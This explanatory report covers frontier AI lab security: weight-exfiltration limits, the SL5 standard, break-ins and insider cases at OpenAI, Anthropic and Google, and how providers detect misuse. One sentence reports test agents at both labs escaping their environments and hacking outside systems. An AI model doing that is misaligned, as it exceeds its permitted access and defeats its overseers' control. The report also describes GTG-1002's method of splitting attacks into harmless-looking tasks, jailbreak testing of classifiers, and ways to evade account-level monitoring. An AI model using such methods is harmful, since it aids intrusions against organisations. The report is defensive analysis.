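| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 500 days | 100 days |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |

The last two rows are RAND's own suggestions. At SL4, RAND would limit the combined output of all network connections to about 5% of the weights a year and enforce the limit in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more. At SL5, it would let at most 50 GB a month leave the isolated network by any means, including on disks. For a one-terabyte model, that is twelve times the SL4 allowance, but several people would have to review and approve everything that left, so the security depends more on their review than on the limit.

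Some of RAND's figures for SL3 don't fit together well. It suggests limiting the restricted server's output to less than 1% of the weights a year, but also allowing up to 50 researchers a gigabyte a month each. Together they could take out 600 GB a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model. The quota works well against one dishonest researcher, who would need more than 80 years to copy the full model, but poorly against a hacker who has taken over all 50 accounts.

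The experts disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate use and still not work. Part of the disagreement may come from what the model is used for. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% of the model's size per year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token, this allows about 400 tokens a second, enough for eight conversations at 50 tokens a second. A laboratory could run many separate installations, each with its own limit, but it could hardly serve millions of customers this way. The limit is much more workable for a model that a few hundred researchers use internally.

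A limit also only needs to hold for as long as the stolen model is worth having. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's hacking tests, so a model that took two years to copy would probably be less useful than the open models available by then. But the method fails if developers learn to make small models as dangerous as today's large ones, because a small file gets through any practical limit quickly. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, which is why SL4 and SL5 include so many rules about doors, phones and USB ports.

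### The draft standard for SL5

RAND left open how a company would build an SL5 laboratory. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to answer this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The document's contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

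The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers only what companies have to plan years ahead. It adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. An edition updated in June 2026 has 43 controls in ten families.

In the draft, all work on protected models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Inside this network, the weights are kept in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves", which run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits the data that can leave an enclave. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, but they can experiment more freely on the wider network, where they don't have direct access to the weights.

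The slowest parts to prepare are these:

- **Buildings.** They would follow the US rules for rooms in which officials handle intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with shielding against radio signals, windows are generally forbidden, and people enter through two interlocking doors. It is difficult to add all this to an existing data centre.
- **Chips.** Data should stay encrypted until it is inside the AI chip, so that a thief who controls the rest of the computer or taps the cables gets nothing useful. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the computer's main processor for this protection, and chip makers do not promise security against physical attacks. Chip designs take years, so AI companies have to ask for such features early.
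- **Staff.** The company would sort its staff into five levels of trust. Only people at the highest level could enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

RAND hoped that special hardware would one day let a company serve the public at SL5, but Thiergart and colleagues rule out any publicly accessible system on the protected network. Their main example is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best model may be worth more used internally than sold as a product. If the company later wants to sell access to that model, it has to run the customer copy somewhere less secure. SL5 would therefore suit a model that a company has decided not to release, and would be of little use for one like Claude Fable 5.

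The draft leaves some large questions open. Private companies may not be able to screen staff well enough to find a foreign agent, because they lack the government's powers and information. Nobody can reliably detect training data that an attacker has doctored to corrupt a model. The draft also forbids direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings, so a company would have to move large amounts of data between them on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which would be a serious problem for companies that can't get enough power or chips in one place.

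### Protecting research ideas

A laboratory could guard its weights perfectly and still lose most of its lead, because a rival who learns its methods can train a similar model. In a July 2026 study of this problem, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing two years of improvements would let a rival reach the same performance with an eighth of the computation, which would also weaken controls on chips.

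Research methods take up little data, and they exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. A limit on outgoing data is useless for protecting them, because at the SL4 rate for a one-terabyte model, a two-page memo of 5 kilobytes would leave in about three seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain research methods. The people they consulted considered the ones that rely on people highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. An employee may say too much at a conference or a party.

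They mainly propose dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. They define five levels of protection for methods, which a company would add to its protection of the weights. The first two require little more than good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, separate networks for different groups and a programme against insider threats. The fourth and fifth could require shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on whom researchers may talk to and where they may travel. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its methods, for example the fourth for weights and the second for methods.

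Strict secrecy slows research. People often solve a problem because a colleague on another team has seen it before, and they can't do this if neither may describe their work. Isolating the weights also slows research, including safety research that depends on looking inside a model. If a careful laboratory falls behind a careless one, the most valuable model ends up in the laboratory that protects it least.

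The best answer to this objection is to prepare strict measures without using them yet, as both Nevo and the SL5 Task Force recommend. A company could build suitable rooms and order suitable chips while its researchers carried on as before. But preparation works less well for methods than for weights. A company can move a model's weights into an enclave the day the model proves dangerous, but by then several hundred people will already know the methods used to build it.

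### What the law requires

Companies have good commercial reasons to protect their models, but Nevo argues that they will still spend too little. They would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that invests heavily in security may lose ground to competitors that don't. The European Union and California have both passed laws on the subject, but neither requires a minimum RAND level.

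The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains what adequate protection means. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

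Under the code, a developer states which attackers it intends to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum corresponds roughly to SL3. The code also lists measures much like RAND's, such as tracking every copy of the weights, hardening the interfaces, screening staff and commissioning outside security reviews. It exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so it accounts for marginal risk much as the US export rule did.

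California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. They may leave out details that would help an attacker. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million each. The law doesn't say how good the security has to be, so a company can comply by following a framework that commits it to little.

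The two sets of rules also differ on when a theft must be reported. The EU code expects a developer to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. In California, the theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its model and kept it for its own use would probably not have to report the theft there.

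## Break-ins and outside assessments at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level at which a laboratory should keep out criminal groups and insiders but not a leading state's intelligence service. The newspaper cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

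### Where the two companies stand

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). This is a weakness, because an assessor without access can read a company's policies and talk to people who know it, but can't check whether the machines enforce those policies or whether someone has left a copy of the weights on a forgotten server. But the error could go either way, and a forgotten copy would make the true security level lower than reported.

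Anthropic had already said something similar about itself in a risk report published on 14 August 2026. It wrote that it had designed its protections against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's close reading of that report, notes that Anthropic put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else has found. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet withstand such attackers.

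Anthropic falls a little short of SL3 if "sophisticated insiders" includes a skilled employee acting alone, but it could be at SL3 if the term means only people whom a state has recruited or planted. Either reading fits "at or just below", so Anthropic's objection to RAND's method does little to undermine the result. The public evidence on OpenAI is weaker and comes mainly from the Financial Times' sources and Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security. She told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

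The companies do seem to have improved. When RAND (2024) announced its study of weight security, it said laboratories had not widely adopted any of its priority measures. Anthropic now lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access, and a rule that only authorized programs may run. But it blacked out caveats on six of them in the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how completely any one control works. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

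Progress has also been slow. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. If both that estimate and the Financial Times report are right, the two companies advanced by less than one level in eighteen months. Both assessments are rough, and Thiergart said hers had no public source.

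Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect because it gets new computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because attackers gain from better models faster than defenders do. It also says that stealing weights becomes more attractive as model providers check customers more strictly and make models harder to copy through an API. Better API controls therefore raise the standard that laboratory security has to meet.

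### Hacktron at OpenAI

In late July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's internal systems. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. India TV News' *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* reports that they went from the first sign of a flaw to internal access in under 72 hours.

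The researchers took over several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One account gave them access to the company's internal code. They submitted a change to an internal repository to prove they had got in, and then stopped. They did not report reaching any weights.

OpenAI learned of the break-in from the researchers, and no earlier alarm appears in the published accounts. It fixed its part of the problem in about 14 hours, thanked the team and paid $6,500. OpenAI and the researchers give consistent accounts of what happened.

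The break-in at OpenAI is most worrying because it took so little time and money. According to NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, it took an AI agent a few days and the researchers only a few hours. It was part of a two-month project that also found flaws in Slack, Zoom and Meta's systems and used less than $3,000 of AI services in total. The team first tried Claude Opus 4.8, which failed over several sessions, and succeeded after Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. They had a special version of Claude for qualified security professionals.

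A bill of $3,000 is within the budget that RAND assigns to a professional hacker working alone (OC2), although this team had three people. The researchers argue that with AI, work that once took a well-resourced team months now takes days. If so, the SL3 measures RAND listed in 2024 may not stop a criminal group in 2026, because the group can do more with the same budget.

This is only one team's experience. The researchers may have learned something from the failed attempts with Opus 4.8, so the new model may not be the only reason they succeeded. The $3,000 also excludes their time and training, and a newcomer without that training might have made no progress.

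### Cathedral at Anthropic

Cathedral is a security start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. It broke into Anthropic under Anthropic's bounty programme and reported its findings in early October, according to Inc. Russia, relaying the Washington Post. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* says that human researchers had tried for a few days without success, and that AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

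The agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages on Slack. Some of the messages were about the company's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

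The 12 hours don't show how much the AI agents contributed. Anthropic says the researchers spent those first days attacking its own software and only then turned to suppliers' software. The agents may have succeeded partly because the target was easier. Security researchers quoted by TRT Haber blamed a basic lapse in the handling of suppliers' software and did not consider the attack sophisticated.

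Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the break-in was. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else used the flaws, and restored the affected services only after the suppliers confirmed their repairs. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum, in line with normal practice.

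Cathedral and Anthropic both had money at stake. Cathedral sells AI-based security to companies and the US government, and had recently won contracts from three federal agencies. It has raised $160 million from investors, who value it at $1.4 billion. Infobae describes an alarming report as Cathedral's best advertisement. Anthropic had reason to play the matter down, because the story appeared hours after the company filed to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, gave the most useful opinion. He reviewed the findings at the Washington Post's request, considered them serious and said Anthropic could have done much better.

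An unnamed Trump administration official concluded that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That is probably right about Anthropic's office systems, but it is weak evidence about the security of the weights.

### Office systems and the weights

Infobae describes each laboratory as two companies in one. The first keeps its models under tight security, while the second uses ordinary business software to pay salaries and schedule meetings. According to Infobae, the intruders broke into the second but failed to get into the first.

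Neither break-in shows whether the protection around the weights would have held. Hacktron stopped once it had proved its access, and no public account describes Cathedral trying to reach the weights. RAND's SL3 test would show whether that protection holds. In the test, expert attackers start with an employee's login, which is roughly as far as Hacktron got.

Research methods have much less protection than model weights. They depend largely on the security of office systems, which failed at both companies. Between them, Hacktron and Cathedral reached code, meeting transcripts and chat messages, where a thief might find research methods. Nobody has said whether the material included valuable research.

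Malicious attackers have also gained access to OpenAI's code. Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that a campaign against widely used software packages compromised two employees' devices in 2026. The attackers reached a limited number of internal code repositories and the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI. The company then replaced the certificates. The attackers had planted malicious code in hundreds of packages, so they may not have been targeting OpenAI specifically.

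### Two insider cases

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI had found the device on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* reports that the company used its own AI models to trace the recorder to the engineer.

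Prosecutors say the employee was not authorised to enter the room, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera at the time and that investigators later found a similar recorder in a bag with his identification. OpenAI says it has evidence that he planned to place more recorders.

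The engineer is charged with attempting to intercept conversations, and the criminal complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, he wanted to know what executives tell each other in a meeting, which controls on weights do not protect.

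The case against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, has gone much further in court. Ding began copying confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. During that time he was talking to one Chinese start-up about a senior job, and in 2023 he founded another. The files described the chips, networks and software Google uses to build computers for training AI models, and the charges did not concern model weights. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages.

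Google noticed the uploads only in December 2023, about eighteen months after the first one, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Ding told an internal investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. He resigned soon afterwards, having booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Thiergart observes that most people regard Google as a leader in security, so a less careful company might have taken longer to notice or never noticed.

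In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described a theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found that the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The case is good evidence that an employee can take AI secrets for a long time unnoticed, but not that a state directed Ding.

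Ding received a sentence of a year less one day in prison, which the judge considered above the usual range of zero to six months. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the State Department imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities connected to him. These penalties came more than four years after the first upload. They may deter an engineer who plans to stay in the United States, but would probably do little to deter one who expects to be in Beijing before anyone notices.

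### What the lack of known thefts shows

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. It may be that nobody has succeeded, or that a company has not detected a theft or not announced it.

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the probability that a theft has happened, as someone would judge it before considering the silence, and let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. The probability of a theft, given the silence, is then

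p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%. The silence lowers the probability to about 4% if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to about 28% if one in ten does.

Criminals would probably try to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom, so a theft by them would be fairly likely to become known. An intelligence service would do better to use its copy quietly, and RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had never become public. The absence of known thefts is therefore decent evidence that criminals have failed, but almost no evidence about whether states have.

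Daily Sabah mentions an AI researcher turned whistleblower who suggested, without offering proof, that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic. A spy inside either company is plausible, and Ding's case shows why it might take a long time to find one, but the allegation is not evidence that there is one.

The lack of reports of larger failures would be more reassuring if laboratories reliably noticed smaller ones. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, which Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected. The key had worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was probably the same episode that Bloomberg reported that month. Anthropic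 ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody took weights or customer data.

Anthropic also found that the classifiers meant to block dangerous biology requests had been switched off for eleven months for traffic on the same suppliers' platforms. The same setting turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic could not tell from the empty log whether anyone had made such requests. It later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

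In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic also left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describe these break-ins. OpenAI did not know about its agents' break-in for a week.

Laboratories may be better at spotting the theft of their weights than these failures suggest. A large model's files are much bigger than a memo or an access key, and the machines that hold them get closer attention than a supplier's platform. OpenAI also found the recorder within days, and Anthropic noticed at least part of what Cathedral was doing. But the attackers who matter most here have the time and skill to avoid setting off alarms.

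### What the companies have changed

Both companies have recruited from American intelligence and law enforcement. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 24 November that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In 2025 OpenAI made an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years its head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and its national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

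OpenAI has also closed off some office areas with turnstiles and what the Financial Times calls "tented spaces", and it separates visitor meeting rooms from private ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

These measures deal with insiders, whom Anthropic had partly put out of scope in August. Before it listed its shares in November, Anthropic told investors that people regularly apply for jobs under false identities and that states or competitors may put pressure on staff after they join. A turnstile does nothing against a state that knows of software flaws nobody else has found, which was the other threat Anthropic had left out. Defending against such a state requires isolated machines and new hardware, which take years.

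Stricter information rules also affect employees who are not spies. On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information. The researchers published a letter objecting to the abrupt dismissals. A company that wants its staff to raise safety concerns has to enforce such rules without making staff afraid to speak.

### What critics want governments to require

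Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require them to. Rosen said stronger protection would involve isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and giving fewer employees access. She acknowledged that this could slow model development, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and security specialists with the companies.

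In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) makes the more radical argument that the government should treat the leading laboratories as strategic national assets. Arnold was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had proposed a law that would make developers disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold argues that disclosure can't stop espionage. Anthropic's risk report partly supports both positions, because the public knows about the gap in Anthropic's security only through the company's disclosure, which did not close it.

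Military practice would be hard to copy, though. Thiergart points out that many of the laboratories' technical staff are not American citizens, that US security clearances take too long for the industry, and that strictly separating information would reduce productivity too much. Thiergart would rather reward companies for reaching a high security level, for example with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. This seems more workable for the next few years than a legal duty to reach SL4 or SL5, which no developer could meet soon. But companies could decline the rewards, possibly including the one with the most dangerous model.

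A duty to admit qualified assessors would be easier to meet. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems. He was talking about models' capabilities and safety measures, but the same access would answer his company's objection to RAND's assessments. The assessors could start with an employee's login, about where Hacktron stopped, and test whether they can reach the weights from there.

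## An espionage campaign run through Claude, and how providers detect misuse

A spy who can't steal a model's weights can still open an account and use the model. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It labelled the group GTG-1002, banned its accounts and published its findings on 13 November. Nobody had taken any weights, so the only control that applied was Anthropic's monitoring of its own service.

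### What GTG-1002 did

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was backed by the Chinese state and targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins but did not name the victims.

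The group had built an automated system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A person chose a target, and the system then gave Claude a series of small technical tasks, such as looking for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms, and each task looked harmless by itself. People still approved the main steps, including when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

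Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish the calculation. Its two worked examples imply that Claude's share was even larger when measured by time. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share was about 3–5% of the total time, though it included the most important decisions.

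If people do 10–20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check Claude's results. The findings were often overstated, and some of the reported passwords did not work.

Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't work out how long detection took. It said only that the operators' cover story kept them unnoticed for long enough to launch the campaign, and that their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, said in sworn testimony included in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) that the group had also invested heavily in getting around Anthropic's safeguards and detection.

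Over ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the campaign extended, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. An immediate ban stops one account but warns the group, while waiting may reveal more accounts but lets the attacks continue. Either way, a ban can't recover stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had given other teams its access to some networks, and those teams could carry on without Claude.

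### Doubts about Anthropic's account

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some researchers and AI practitioners called Anthropic's account "made up" or overstated. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports more specific criticisms. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, doubted that attackers could get so much out of a model that often frustrates everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. They mostly used free tools that defenders already know how to detect, and most of their attacks failed.

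Little evidence supports the claim that Anthropic invented the campaign, and the company repeated its main findings under oath. But outsiders can't check its attribution of the campaign to the Chinese state, because Anthropic published neither its evidence for the link nor technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have compared with their own records. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publication. The summary had said that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but Claude made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

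Beaumont may be right that the methods were old, but the campaign could still be dangerous if AI made them much cheaper to use. The low success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same 30 targets.

Later cases make Anthropic's account of what AI can do for attackers more believable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, who used Claude to get into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. This report also comes from Anthropic, which benefits when people think its models are powerful, but for several of the 2026 cases the company published technical traces that others can check.

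### From the customer's identity to warnings for other companies

Monitoring starts at sign-up, when a provider can check a customer's name, payment details and location. Anthropic refuses service in some countries, but customers there get round this by using virtual private networks, which disguise their location, or by buying access from unauthorised resellers. Others steal an API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer's software. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners.

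Identity checks are more useful when customers must pass them to get extra access. Anthropic blocks some riskier requests from ordinary users of its most capable models but allows them from security professionals in its Cyber Verification Program.

Classifiers then examine the requests and answers themselves. They can stop an exchange before the user gets anything useful, for example when someone asks for ransomware. They work within seconds and cover every customer, but they are poor at recognising a harmful project from one small part of it.

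A provider has to review an account's activity over days or weeks to find such projects. GTG-1002 was detected through its sustained activity, although a simple summary of its methods would have looked ordinary. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to compare 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16 and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its software chained the techniques together with little human help. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect long sequences of automated steps.

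Human investigators have to decide what a suspicious pattern means. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, and planned to do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Investigators also rely on outsiders. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

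Bans are quick and easy to impose, but users can open new accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, and the operator returned within days. A ban therefore keeps someone out only as long as the provider can recognise them under another name.

Finally, a provider can warn others. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude wrote messages for invented people while other companies' models made their pictures and suggested replies. No single AI company could see the whole scheme. Anthropic shared details with the other AI companies and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

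### One hundred attacks among 100 million conversations

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious, and that its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The classifier raises 95 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. In general, if a share p of conversations is malicious, and the classifier catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of alarms that are real is

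ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Here that is about 0.1%, or one alarm in 1,050. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the provider needs about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day. It could instead block every flagged conversation automatically, but that would block 100,000 harmless ones to stop 95 attacks.

A second classifier can reduce the false alarms by checking only what the first one flagged. That is about a thousandth of the traffic, so the provider can use a larger and slower model. If the second classifier catches 95% of the attacks that reach it, the benefit depends on how often it also flags the harmless traffic that the first one flagged by mistake.

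| Arrangement | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 100,000 | 2,085 |
| Second classifier repeats 5% of the false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 106 |
| Second classifier repeats 0.1% of the false alarms | 90 | 100 | 4 |

The last row is too optimistic because it relies on the two classifiers making unrelated mistakes. If one classifier misclassifies a chemistry teacher's question, another trained on similar examples often will too. But even the setup in the middle row reduces the work by about 95%, though it misses five more attacks.

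Reviewing whole accounts can do still better, including against attackers who divide their work into harmless-looking pieces. Suppose that the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and that five of these accounts are hostile. Their owners hide their purpose so well that the classifier flags only 30% of their conversations. The provider investigates any account with at least three flags. If q is the chance of a flag on one conversation, the chance of at least three in 20 is

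1 − (1 − q)^20 − 20q(1 − q)^19 − 190q²(1 − q)^18.

This probability is about 96% for a hostile account, with q at 30%, and about one in 900,000 for a harmless one, with q at 0.1%. At that rate, the provider would investigate about six innocent customers. In practice there would be many more, because someone who teaches computer security will set off the classifier repeatedly. An attacker can also defeat the method by using 20 accounts for one conversation each. To catch that attacker, the provider has to link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card or network address.

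### How well classifiers hold up under attack

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of this kind of defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers used written rules about permitted and forbidden content to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that read users' requests and one that read the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successor, reports that the original added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

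Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, had testers try to break several versions. They looked for a universal jailbreak, here meaning one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as one from an unprotected model. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

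| System | Testers' queries | High-risk attacks found | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None |

Reading a request and its answer together makes disguised answers easier to recognise, but a classifier that does this used about 50% more compute than separate classifiers. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a better one. Together with other improvements, this cut compute use by a factor of 5.4.

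In the table, the newer systems look about twice as strong, but the numbers are small. At the old system's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, and would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The evidence for the two-stage system is stronger, with five attacks found compared with about eleven expected at the old rate. However, the researchers had changed the questions and the rewards by then. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

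The final system adds probes, which are very small classifiers that read the model's internal calculations while it writes. They need almost no extra computation because the model has already done those calculations. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got all eight answers in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system uses less than a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that reads both sides. If the original overhead of 23% is a fair starting point, the new overhead is about 1%.

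The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not block anyone. This is a large improvement on 0.38%, but is still 50,000 exchanges in every 100 million. Most of them are probably harmless, since real attempts to build such weapons must be very rare.

A hundred hours is little time for an intelligence agency, or even for the lone professional hacker in RAND's scale, who has several weeks. But against the two newer systems in the table, the testers needed more than 100,000 queries for each high-risk attack they found. An attacker who tried that many on a live service would leave many blocked requests for the provider to investigate. A jailbreak can also make the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks on the older system to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with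 the other. They warn that other attacks may reduce performance less.

All these tests concern weapons knowledge. Hacking may be harder to police because defenders ask for much of the same help as attackers. AISI developed a limited jailbreak of Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards in only hours, but AISI and Anthropic used different questions and standards of success, so the times aren't comparable.

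### What threat reports can and can't measure

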